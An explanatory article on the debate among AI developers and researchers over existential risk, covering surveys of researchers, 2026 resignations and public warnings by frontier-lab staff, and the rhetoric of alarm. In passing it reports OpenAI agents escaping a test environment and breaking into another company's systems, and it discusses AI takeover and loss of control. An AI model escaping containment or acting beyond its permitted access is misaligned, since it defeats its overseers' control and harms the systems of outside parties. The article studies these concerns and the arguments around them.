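# Fear, Caution and the Rhetoric of AI Risk among AI Developers and Researchers

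## The terms of the dispute and who takes part in it

Some developers of artificial intelligence (AI) warn publicly that it could kill large numbers of people or pass permanently out of human control. Others in the profession think these warnings are fanciful or distract from harms AI already causes. The dispute also covers whether frightening language is honest, whether it persuades anyone, who gains from it, and whether calm people understand the danger better or worse than frightened ones. The argument reached a mass audience in 2026, after employees of leading AI companies gave blunt public warnings and some chief executives called for slower development.

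Most of the warnings concern existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanent, severe loss of human control over the future. They are usually directed at the frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI systems, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

### Feeling fear, expressing it, arguing and urging caution

A person can feel afraid of AI. Expressing fear is a public act that may reflect the feeling more or less accurately. Arguing that a danger is real means giving reasons, which a listener can check without knowing the speaker's state of mind. Urging caution means recommending an action, such as more testing or slower development. Speakers and listeners often confuse these and treat one as proof of another.

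Remarks from autumn 2026 in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) illustrate the difference. Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit, wrote that he now expected an "intelligence explosion" (a runaway acceleration of AI progress) in 2027, and that he was "scared, sad, and angry". Events can refute his forecast, but a critic can dispute his feelings only by doubting that he has them. Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, argued that if AI systems speed up AI research, and the improved systems speed it up further, the resulting systems could quickly develop new weapons and overpower humanity. A critic can deny that this feedback loop will occur, or that it would lead to such weapons, regardless of how Cotra feels.

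In a BBC interview reproduced in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, called a 10% chance of extinction within a decade not unreasonable but said nobody knows how to estimate it. He urged caution because of that uncertainty. Public statements about AI risk also may not reflect how afraid the speakers are. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, claimed in a post carried in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) that executives choose sensible-sounding words for the press and voice fear in private.

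A fear appeal is a message that describes a threat in order to change what people believe or do. This definition depends on the message's purpose, so it can include a dry technical forecast and exclude a private confession of dread.

Alarmism is the charge that a warning overstates a danger or its certainty. Complacency is the charge that someone understates a danger or fails to act on it. Accusing someone of overstating or understating a danger implies knowing roughly how large it is, but a person with an accurate estimate can still be complacent by doing nothing about it. The same speaker can attract both charges. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% looks alarmist to a colleague who puts it at one in a million, and complacent to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares. "Doomer"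 is a mostly hostile label for someone who thinks AI is likely to cause human extinction, and it implies that the person is alarmist.

### The dispute from 2015 to 2023

In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, said that he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. The comparison allows that the problem could arise one day, but it depends on that day being far off, so it weakens as the expected date gets closer. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, began surveying AI researchers in 2016. The Hungarian business site Portfolio reports in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) that respondents that year gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. By late 2024 that date had moved up to 2042.

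On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter. Its signatories called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not. They warned of propaganda and lost jobs as well as loss of control. Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio and eventually more than 30,000 others signed the letter, but no frontier lab paused training in response.

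The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, followed with a one-sentence statement on 30 May 2023. The signatories declared that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", and ranked that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. None of those three executives had signed the March letter, probably in large part because its signatories demanded an action that would have halted the labs' main work. The May signatories asserted a danger without specifying what anyone should do about it.

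### What "pace" and "slowdown" mean

A slowdown is a deliberate reduction in the speed at which companies develop the most capable AI systems. Several of its supporters in 2026 preferred the word "pacing". Neither word implies withdrawing AI products already on sale, and both cover measures of very different severity. A company can delay a release or halt a training run on its own, competitors can agree on a common limit, and a government can ban a kind of system. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) mentions a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders proposed in September 2026 to ban the development of artificial superintelligence.

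An agreement among competitors may breach American antitrust law, as the Russian newspaper Kommersant pointed out in *Politico*, its report on a poll by the American outlet Politico. Some insiders think companies exaggerate such difficulties. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, told Reuters that the labs overstate how far they face a pure coordination problem and that they could stop unilaterally, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

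The meaning of "slower" also depends on the speed used for comparison. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded in November 2026 that development there, as measured by scores on well-specified tests, was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders cannot check the estimate. If it is about right, the company could cut its speed by a third and still develop AI faster than it used to.

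### The participants

The lab leaders and staff who warn of catastrophe are also building the technology, which gives them inside knowledge and exposes them to suspicion. They include Amodei, Altman and researchers such as Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. In The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, Nanda puts the chance that AI leads to human extinction at 10% or more and calls that "ridiculously high". Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic on aligning AI systems with human values, gives a similar figure for the next decade in the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).

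Independent safety researchers work mostly at nonprofits and universities, though some have ties to the labs. METR relies on the labs' cooperation for access to their systems, and Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, sits on OpenAI's board. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Christiano, speaking for himself, on a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Mother Jones describes a small, closely connected community (Christiano and Cotra are married) whose premises other researchers contest. Its members also disagree among themselves. Most expect the extreme dangers to be a few years away rather than a few months.

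Researchers who stress present harms, among them Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, study biased decisions, invented facts, surveillance and the treatment of the workers who label training data. Many of them make the distraction claim, that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes. But people can worry about both. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a three-round Delphi study, in which 272 experts rated 24 risks and could revise their ratings after seeing the group's answers. Assuming business as usual, they judged 18 of the 24 to have a more than 10% probability of catastrophic outcomes by 2030. Assuming pragmatic countermeasures, five remained above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power. These five include concerns usually associated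 with each camp. A loss of more than $100 billion could count as catastrophic, which is a low bar compared with extinction.

People who consider extinction fears unfounded have different reasons. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has argued that present methods will not produce human-level intelligence and that engineers can design later systems to remain controllable. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen has argued that software has no desires and that delaying AI itself causes deaths. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the experts who knew least about AI safety research were also the least concerned about catastrophe. A single survey cannot establish whether learning about this research makes people more concerned or whether people who are already worried are more likely to study it.

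Politicians are on both sides of the dispute. President Trump rejected Sanders's proposed ban, arguing that America should lead the AI race. Their voters are less clearly divided. In a September 2026 poll of 2,064 American adults, conducted by Public First for Politico and reported by The Blaze, 58% of respondents on the left and 44% on the right favoured a pause in development.

### How common the concern is among researchers

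People who speak up in public select themselves, so their number is weak evidence of what the profession as a whole believes. The best-known attempt to measure those beliefs is a series of surveys by AI Impacts. The group ran the fourth round in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. It emailed 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in 2023 at one of six leading venues (five conferences and a journal). According to Portfolio, 2,052 people responded, about 10%, and 1,580 remained after the organisers removed those invited by mistake.

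AI Impacts asked respondents how likely they thought it that further progress in AI would lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Earlier rounds of the survey used the same wording, which *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reprints from 2023. Some randomly chosen respondents instead received a version limited to the next hundred years or one about human inability to control advanced AI. Across the three versions, 1,489 people answered, and their mean estimate was 18.2%. About 51% gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

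Because these figures cover "disempowerment" as well as extinction, they combine respondents who expect people to survive under the permanent control of machines with those who expect everybody to die. It is therefore wrong to report them in a headline as the odds of extinction.

On the general version, the median rose from 5% in 2023 to 10%, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. The median may overstate the change in opinion, because people tend to answer such questions in round numbers, and when only about half of them say 10% or more, a small shift can move the median from one round number to the next. The commentator Richard Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, notes that the quartiles of the 2024 answers lie at 1%, 10% and 25%, and takes this wide spread as evidence that the field cannot agree on anything. He is right that there is no consensus on a number,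 but half the field puts the chance of such an outcome at 10% or higher, so there is no consensus that the danger is negligible either.

Respondents agreed more about AI safety research than about the pace of AI development. About 72% wanted more safety research, or much more. When asked which global pace over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one; support for "much slower" grew from 5% to 9%. If the questions about pace and the chance of disaster drew similar respondents, at least a sixth saw a 10% chance of disaster and still did not favour slowing down. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the report on the 2023 round, found that 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, and that nearly half of this group still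 gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction.

Extinction is not researchers' main worry. In the 2024 round, 83% said AI making false information easier to spread was cause for substantial or extreme concern, while 46% said the same of powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio cites a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could answer in their own words. The results are compatible, since a person can take a risk seriously without ranking it first.

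The survey's obvious weakness is that nine in ten of the people invited did not take part. If all of them would have answered below 10%, the share answering 10% or more would fall from 51% to about 5%. That extreme case is implausible, but it shows how much the result could depend on who replied. An audience at a Harvard event on AI risk answered an adapted version of the same question and gave a median of around 50%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes much of the difference from the survey's result to self-selection.

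Katja Grace, who leads the survey, answers this criticism in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, the organisers paid participants, and about 95% of those who began the 2023 survey finished it. Among respondents who had given little or no thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, the median in 2023 was 5%, the same as for all respondents. This last point is the most persuasive, because these people had little reason to take part just to raise an alarm. However, the response rate in that round was 15%, and it has since dropped by a third.

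Survey answers depend on how the question is worded. In 2023, the median estimate of the chance of extinction was 10% when the question specified inability to control AI, but 5% when it asked about AI advances in general, even though loss of control is only one way those advances could cause extinction. Respondents in 2024 gave a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task by 2042, but the same chance of every occupation being automated only by 2098. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, objected to the framing of the 2023 questions in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Skill in machine learning also does not mean someone can forecast unprecedented events well. Grace accepts that the answers are rough estimates, but defends them as a correction to the belief that nobody who works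 in AI is worried.

The sample probably also includes too few employees of frontier labs, because those labs now publish less at the venues AI Impacts drew on, and the answers predate 2025. There is little newer evidence. In October 2026, Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers, and nearly 40% wanted development of the most advanced systems to slow, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of nine or ten percentage points, too wide to distinguish 40% from the 34% who preferred a slower pace in 2024.

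## What lab staff say about danger, in public and in private

Surveys of AI researchers reach few people inside the frontier labs, so outsiders learn about opinion there mainly from employees who choose to speak. In September 2026 several employees spoke publicly within about a day of each other, and the heads of their companies did the same within the week. How much these statements reveal about beliefs inside the labs depends on why these people spoke and others did not.

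### What an employee weighs before speaking

An employee who thinks the danger is negligible has no warning to give, but one who thinks it is serious also has little reason to speak publicly if they expect that to change nothing. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% and expects legislators to listen may therefore be more willing to make a public statement than a colleague who puts it at 50% and expects no effect.

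The effect people expect a concern to have also influences whether they raise it inside the company or outside it. Alex Turner, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, first objected internally to a contract between Google and the Pentagon that, by his account, contained no restrictions on killer robots or mass spying. Gioino (2026), in *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control*, reports that Turner later testified that he had sent Demis Hassabis, then the lab's chief executive, 25 pages of contract language and oversight measures. Hassabis passed them to two policy executives, and Google signed the contract before the executives had finished evaluating them. Turner left in June 2026.

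Jacob Coxon, the Anthropic researcher whose resignation set off the September episode, did not try anything similar. He told NBC that people who stay to change a lab end up keeping the race between labs going, according to Infobae's *Podría pasar el año que viene* (2026). Other worried employees can reasonably conclude the opposite, since a safety researcher who resigns loses access to the most capable models and any say in how the company trains them.

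Money is the most visible cost. Labs pay researchers partly in shares, which vest, meaning the employee owns them, only after a set period. At Anthropic an employee must stay six months before any shares vest. Coxon resigned after four months and so received none, as he told Axios' *Scoop* (2026), although he kept shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. Axios contrasts him with people who left earlier, particularly from Google, who had worked for years and presumably owned their shares by then.

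Leaving was more expensive for Coxon because Anthropic was weeks away from a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Nolan's *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (2026) reports that by late November it was a public company worth $1 trillion. Coxon said the financial cost barely affected his decision. His sacrifice is some evidence that he meant what he said, though not that he was right.

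Companies sometimes ask departing staff to sign a non-disparagement clause, a promise not to criticise their former employer, and refusing can cost them money. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project refused when he left OpenAI in 2024. According to the Substack writer gcoleman86 in *The OpenAI Whistleblower*, the exit papers would have silenced him for life, and refusing them put at risk close to $2 million in shares that had already vested, whereas the shares Coxon gave up had not. OpenAI dropped the requirement after the terms became public and drew a backlash. Some clauses also forbid the signer to mention the agreement, so outsiders cannot tell whether a former employee who voices no criticism is contented or gagged.

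Loyalty can keep people quiet or soften what they say. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, endorsed Coxon's warning and added in the same post that he believed the company was trying its best.

An employee who warns of extinction may look eccentric in an office where few colleagues take the risk seriously. At Anthropic, concern for reputation may instead encourage such warnings. The company has asked job candidates how they would feel if its stock went to zero, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a report on its hiring. One candidate wrote on Blind, an anonymous workplace forum, that they had admitted they would be unhappy and that the interviewer did not seem to like the answer. This is one unverified anecdote, but a company that selects for commitment to its mission will tend to hire people who already worry about AI, and it takes little courage to express that worry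 among them.

### How private worry becomes public

The first employee to speak out attracts all the attention and any retaliation, but those who follow share both. A company that could dismiss one researcher would find it hard to dismiss a hundred. Until someone speaks out, each worried employee may also take the others' silence for contentment and stay silent too. The economist Timur Kuran calls misrepresenting one's views under social pressure "preference falsification".

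The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 that small differences between people can greatly change how many of them join a collective action. His example was a riot, but the same arithmetic applies to lab employees deciding whether to voice their worries. A lab might have 100 equally worried employees. One will speak whatever the others do, another will speak once one person has, another once two have, and so on up to 99. The first speaks, which is enough for the second, and the chain continues until all 100 have spoken. If the second employee instead needs two people to speak first, the first speaks and nobody follows. Private opinion is the same in both cases, but an observer would count 100 worried employees in the first case and only one in the second.

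In June 2024, 13 current and former lab employees published the "Right to Warn" letter. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI insiders warn of 'human extinction' risk from AI systems*, they claimed that AI companies "possess substantial non-public information" about what their systems can do and cannot be relied on to share it. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that prevent criticism over risks, to set up an anonymous channel to boards and regulators, and not to retaliate against staff who go public after other routes fail. Seven of the 13 had left OpenAI, and the four who still worked there withheld their names.

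Kokotajlo helped organise the letter. He said in a statement that he had left because he "lost hope that they would act responsibly", the New York Post (2024) reported.

In July 2026 nearly 1,400 employees of AI companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, urging the American government to regulate AI and slow its development, according to Scripps News' *‘Gambling with our lives’*. That was more than a hundred times the number who had signed a 2024 letter asking for protection for people who warn about AI. The number may have grown because speaking out had become easier, but deeper worry, a larger workforce or a letter open to staff at more companies could also explain the growth. The two letters also made different requests, and someone unsure about the danger could have supported the 2024 request without wanting the slowdown that the 2026 signatories asked for.

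Individual staff kept leaving between the two letters. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 and posted his resignation letter on X. He wrote that the world was in peril from AI, bioweapons and other connected crises, and that he had seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, in himself and in the organisation. He did not name a specific decision that he considered unsafe, so there was little for the company to rebut or for outsiders to investigate.

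Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August for METR and later wrote that "we may not survive this". He and Coxon had been teammates at the International Mathematical Olympiad, according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*. Coxon told the paper that he took note when Kokotajlo and other members of OpenAI's safety team left. By September, Coxon had several examples to follow. Days before he resigned, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that AI capabilities were advancing faster than researchers' ability to monitor and control them.

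### The statements of September 2026

Coxon was a 27-year-old British mathematician who had spent three years on pretraining, the early stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text, images and code. He joined OpenAI in 2023 and moved to Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety. Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* adds that he had switched to safety research only a week before he resigned. Will DePue, a former colleague, called him a "normal researcher" with typical concerns.

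The former Anthropic researcher first decided only to leave, and then concluded that his resignation could be useful, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*. He says he made the decision alone and afterwards took advice from friends and members of the AI safety community, some of whom then promoted his statements. Critics have cited this help as a sign of a coordinated campaign. It does show that the publicity had organised support, but he could have sought that support without having been recruited.

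On 8 September Jacob Coxon announced his resignation in a thread on X. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reproduces most of the thread. Coxon wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly, and that both were racing towards AI systems that improve themselves. He claimed that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that many executives and senior researchers chose sensible-sounding words for the press but expressed fear in private.

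He then addressed the objection that people who believed this would stop. He wrote that many at OpenAI had not absorbed what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had, but thought they had to build the technology first because nobody else would act responsibly. Coxon called this a gamble that no private company should take on everyone's behalf. He was optimistic about agreements among American labs, partly because of the Hugging Face attack in July, when OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into another company's systems. He was less hopeful about preventing a global race, and thought that doing so might require a temporary ban on improving models. He ended by asking lab researchers to consider calling for different conditions.

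Hubinger replied in public that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put his personal estimate of that happening within the next decade at above 10%. He also wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and was not clearly on track to find one. Mint's *How would AI actually kill us all?* puts his post minutes after Coxon's, Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) places both on the same night, and Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) dates his to the following day.

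In a second post he wrote that the risk from present models was low. He was concerned about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, and he thought this process was moving faster than Anthropic had expected. The company had taken a similar formal position in its August assessment, where it rated the risk of catastrophe from its models as low but said it was "less confident in this assessment" than before, as International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports.

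Some outlets misreported Hubinger's figure. Scripps News gave it as under 10%, the reverse of what he wrote. Free Press Journal reported that it applied only if governments did not tighten regulation and labs did not agree to slow down, but his post set no such condition.

Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, also backed Coxon in a personal capacity. He wrote that developers carried on because of both commercial incentives and the belief that they were racing against less responsible rivals. LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* also quotes his claim that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

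Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, gave the highest figure, a 70% risk without stronger regulation or a coordinated slowdown, according to Free Press Journal. Hubinger stated no condition, so the two estimates can't be compared directly without knowing how likely and how effective Williams thought such measures would be. If he thought them 80% likely and fully effective, his overall estimate would be 14%, close to Hubinger's, but if he thought them unlikely, the two men would disagree sharply.

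Anthropic did not disown its employees. It declined some requests for comment and referred CNN to Hubinger's second post. Staff considering their own statements could now see that a senior colleague had given a figure for the risk of human extinction, said his employer lacked a plan, and kept his job. Business Today's *AI doomsday fears return*, citing The New York Times, reports that one employee wrote on the company's internal chat that "Jacob took the group chat public" and another replied that this was a good thing.

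On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He warned that within six months to a year AI agents might be able to take over parts of the internet, or exert significant control over them. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside the labs, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and seeking international cooperation. He committed Anthropic to accepting outside evaluators unilaterally. He also said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed.

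Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI also agreed, promised to match the commitment on outside evaluators, and said the pace of development had been a "primary topic" of discussion at his company. In a separate post, he said AI could go badly if people lost control of the future to it, or if one person or company used it to impose a worldview on everyone else.

A chief executive who calls for slower development risks losing ground to competitors who ignore the call, so each endorsement makes the next one less risky, much as it does among employees. Public agreement is still far from an actual slowdown. Amodei made three proposals, and the one that he and Altman promised to carry out does not require either company to train its models more slowly.

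More senior people had made much the same argument as Coxon at least four times since 2023 (Lichtenberg, 2026), yet Coxon's thread drew more than 165 million views. The Hugging Face attack and the July letter had prepared the audience, and Hubinger's reply made it hard to dismiss Coxon as one unhappy former employee. A single episode cannot show how much each of these mattered.

### What Coxon did not allege

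Many people called Coxon a whistleblower. He rejects the word because he disclosed no company secrets and only said openly what AI researchers discuss among themselves.

Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but worried that a company under pressure to race would eventually have to cut corners in overseeing its models. Stanciuc notes that Coxon called the safety work at both companies inadequate to the pressure on it, but not fake. Coxon also told NBC that he believed Amodei was acting on his principles. In a broadcast carried by TPT, an American public television station, the reporter Amrith Ramkumar said that, in Coxon's view, competition prevents any private company from developing AI safely.

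He told CNN that the worst current models could do was hack into systems and perhaps damage infrastructure, and he did not claim they could wipe out humanity. He expected the serious danger in about a year, but said it might come in six months or take two or three years.

These limits seem at odds with his opening charge that neither company was acting responsibly, unless he thought it irresponsible to take part in the race at all, however conscientious the company. The charge would then be hard to test, because no leaked document or failed audit could confirm or refute it. A reader who thinks it is better for a careful company to lead the race than a careless one will reject the charge even if every fact in the thread is true.

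Coxon was somewhat more specific in October, when he testified voluntarily before the New York City Council. He said that AI systems now write most of the code at these companies and that people no longer check it that carefully. An inspector with access to a lab's records could investigate that claim. The thread had mostly described what others believed, but he told the council that he himself thought humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI on the current path, possibly leading to extinction.

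### Private fear and public wording

One part of Coxon's claim about softened language is that lab staff fear AI in private, and several people support it. Hubinger and Marks publicly confirmed the belief. Turner, who had left Google DeepMind, wrote that many researchers believed they were building something that could kill everyone. Coxon told WIRED that colleagues at Anthropic called the next year or two "endgame" and "crunch time". According to Infobae, he described engineers there soberly discussing whether next year's AI could produce a virus that kills everyone. He said they were not panicking about current systems but were afraid of what would follow.

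The other part, that senior people deliberately tone this down for the press, rests mainly on Coxon's word. When Hubinger said Coxon was correct, he went on to discuss the belief itself and did not mention how executives talk to journalists. Some of the public record also counts against any broad version of the claim. Amodei told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", and Coxon pointed out that serious leaders in the industry were on record about the potential for human extinction. Since the executives had already disclosed the belief, Coxon is describing at most a difference in tone and emphasis.

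There is some evidence of such a difference. In February 2026 Amodei told The New York Times that something would go wrong with someone's AI system, "hopefully not ours", and called the matter a complex engineering problem. This is a warning, but a much milder one than a discussion of viruses that kill everyone. Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google were more guarded still at the October hearing, where they could not say how big the risk was. Turner told the same council that he put the chance of an AI takeover at about one in three.

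Deceit could explain why executives speak differently about danger in public and in private, but so could a concern about being misunderstood. Lab staff know that a risk estimate of 10% may express deep uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. Axios observes that people outside the labs compare it with the odds they would accept from an aeroplane or a drug. An executive who avoids the number in an interview may be hiding an opinion, or may expect listeners to mistake it for a measurement.

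Leaks give executives another reason to choose their words carefully. Albergotti (2026), in *Anthropic’s Amodei grows up on the job*, writes that Amodei used to share his thoughts openly on Anthropic's Slack and trusted employees to keep them confidential. In March 2026 The Information obtained a memo in which he attacked OpenAI and called President Trump a petty dictator. Amodei apologised and said that the memo did not reflect his "careful or considered views". The memo was about politics rather than extinction, but it shows that his private language could be much harsher than his public language. If his apology was sincere, it also shows that private words are not always a better guide to someone's considered opinion, because people can exaggerate to colleagues.

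### Staff who do not share the alarm

Coxon's account implies that many lab employees are less worried than he is. He wrote that many at OpenAI have not absorbed the stakes, which assumes that they have not thought hard enough about them. They may instead have thought about the stakes and disagreed with him, and he gave no evidence to rule that out.

Yann LeCun, the clearest example of an insider who considered the argument and rejected it, publicly dismissed extinction fears for years while he was Meta's chief AI scientist. If he is right about the limits of present methods, the feedback loop that worries Hubinger will stall, because systems built on those methods cannot become superintelligent by improving one another. The two men disagree about a technical forecast, and either could hold his view without being careless or dishonest.

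Other employees accept that the danger is serious but see no reason to stop work. Coxon used to be one of them. While at OpenAI he worried about superintelligence, but he assumed that governments would coordinate a slowdown if one became necessary. When a friend urged him to leave pretraining because it could be dangerous for the world, he stayed. This was a reasonable position for anyone who trusted governments to act in time, and he gave it up when he lost that trust.

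Coxon and Marks both describe the argument for staying at Anthropic as being that others will build superintelligence anyway, and that a careful developer is less likely to lose control of it than a careless one. Careful people should therefore work at the front of the field. The weak point is the assumption that others will go ahead regardless. If every lab reasons this way, each gives the others a reason to hurry, and a binding agreement among them would remove that reason. Coxon told Axios that he sometimes sensed "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped colleagues justify pushing ahead. A defender can answer that an agreement among American labs would not bind anyone else, and that resigning does not produce an agreement. The strength of the argument for staying depends largely on whether such agreements are feasible.

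Hubinger shares Coxon's fear but judges his employer more kindly, and he has kept his job. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells chips to the labs, said he admired Coxon's courage but questioned his claims about the future. He also called predictions of armageddon irresponsible.

Employees who think the alarm is exaggerated have little reason to say so in public. They expect no disaster, so they see nothing urgent to prevent. With a share sale approaching, it would also look self-serving to say that their company's technology is safe. Their silence is therefore as hard to interpret as the silence of worried colleagues.

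### What the speakers reveal about everyone else

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, defended Coxon against false claims about his career while rejecting his forecast. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026), he argues that three years at two labs qualify Coxon to report thinking there that is common, though presumably not universal. This seems right, because Coxon is a good witness to conversations he took part in but cannot know how the colleagues who avoided them would have answered.

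The employees who supported him were not typical either. Hubinger and Marks work on safety, a field that attracts people who already consider AI dangerous, and Hubinger is also a fellow of Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Safety researchers understand the technical problem better than most people, which is a reason to take their arguments seriously, but this expertise does not make them representative of the engineers, product managers and sales staff who also work at a lab. Hubinger also did not specify who he meant by "we".

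Marks's remark that concern rises with seniority runs against the suspicion that only naive junior staff are frightened. He may well have observed this pattern. Senior people see more of the unreleased research, and if that is what alarms them, the pattern is bad news. But Anthropic's early employees joined a small company founded by people who had left OpenAI over safety, and many of those who stayed are now senior. They might already have been the most worried when they joined. Comparing new and long-serving employees in the same kind of job would help to separate these explanations.

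Far more people, nearly 1,400, signed the July letter, but that total cannot be converted into a percentage of frontier lab staff because the signatories came from AI companies in general. Some may have signed out of concern about concentrated corporate power rather than extinction. Employees who did not sign may have disagreed, feared for their jobs, disliked one sentence or never seen the letter.

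The witnesses at the October hearing were a selected group too. The council subpoenaed Turner and Kokotajlo, which is unusual for that body, but both had already spoken out. Testimony from a randomly chosen employee would have revealed more about ordinary opinion in the labs.

A confidential survey with a high response rate would reveal even more, especially with separate questions about the size of the danger and the preferred pace of development. The closest substitute is AI Impacts' survey of published researchers. Hubinger's estimate is higher than that survey's median of 10%, and the real gap is wider than the numerical one because he counted only extinction within the next decade.

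## How warnings are worded, and the dispute over tone

Evan Hubinger worded his warning as a number with a time limit. Other speakers compare AI with nuclear weapons, admit they are frightened, or describe AI as a living creature, and people who want to calm the public have their own stock phrases. Each of these wordings commits the speaker to some claim, but most also lead listeners to believe things the speaker has not claimed and might not be able to defend.

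### Devices that raise alarm

A speaker who puts the chance of extinction at 10% is reporting a degree of belief. The figure is more definite than "serious risk", which could mean anything from 1% to 90%, but nobody has a record of comparable cases to calculate it from. A critic can fairly ask which event the number covers, by what date, and whether it assumes that governments do nothing.

People often multiply the estimated chance of an AI catastrophe by the number of lives at stake. A 10% chance of killing 8 billion people gives an expected loss of 800 million lives, and even a 0.1% chance gives 8 million. Both results are large enough to make AI an urgent concern, so a speaker who relies on this calculation needs to show that the chance is not negligible, but gains little by defending 10% in particular.

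Dates make a warning more urgent and, in principle, testable. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, Amodei writes that "powerful AI" could be one to two years away but could also be considerably further off. He defines it as systems that are smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can work alone for days or weeks. The wording reflects his uncertainty, but few outcomes could prove it wrong. His estimate is for when such systems will arrive, and he says in a footnote that many of their effects on society may take a few years longer. Someone who remembers only "one to two years" will probably think he was predicting when a catastrophe would happen.

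The signatories of the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The evidence for the AI risk is weaker than for the other two, though the comparison may lead readers to think it is equally good. Nuclear weapons have destroyed two cities, pandemics have killed millions, and scientists understand how both do it. A person can consistently think that AI deserves comparable attention and deny that anyone has comparable proof. The comparison with nuclear weapons also hints at a remedy, because states control those weapons through treaties and inspections. It would take a separate argument to show that the same methods would work on software that people can copy.

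Amodei prefers to compare AI to a foreign power. He asks readers to imagine 50 million people, each far more capable than any Nobel laureate, appearing somewhere in the world in about 2027 and acting ten times as fast as everyone else. A competent official, he writes, would probably call this the most serious national security threat in a century, "possibly ever". That seems right for the country he describes, but a real country has a government and interests, and people dispute whether millions of AI systems would share any purpose. Amodei concedes the analogy is imperfect because the systems' motives could vary widely.

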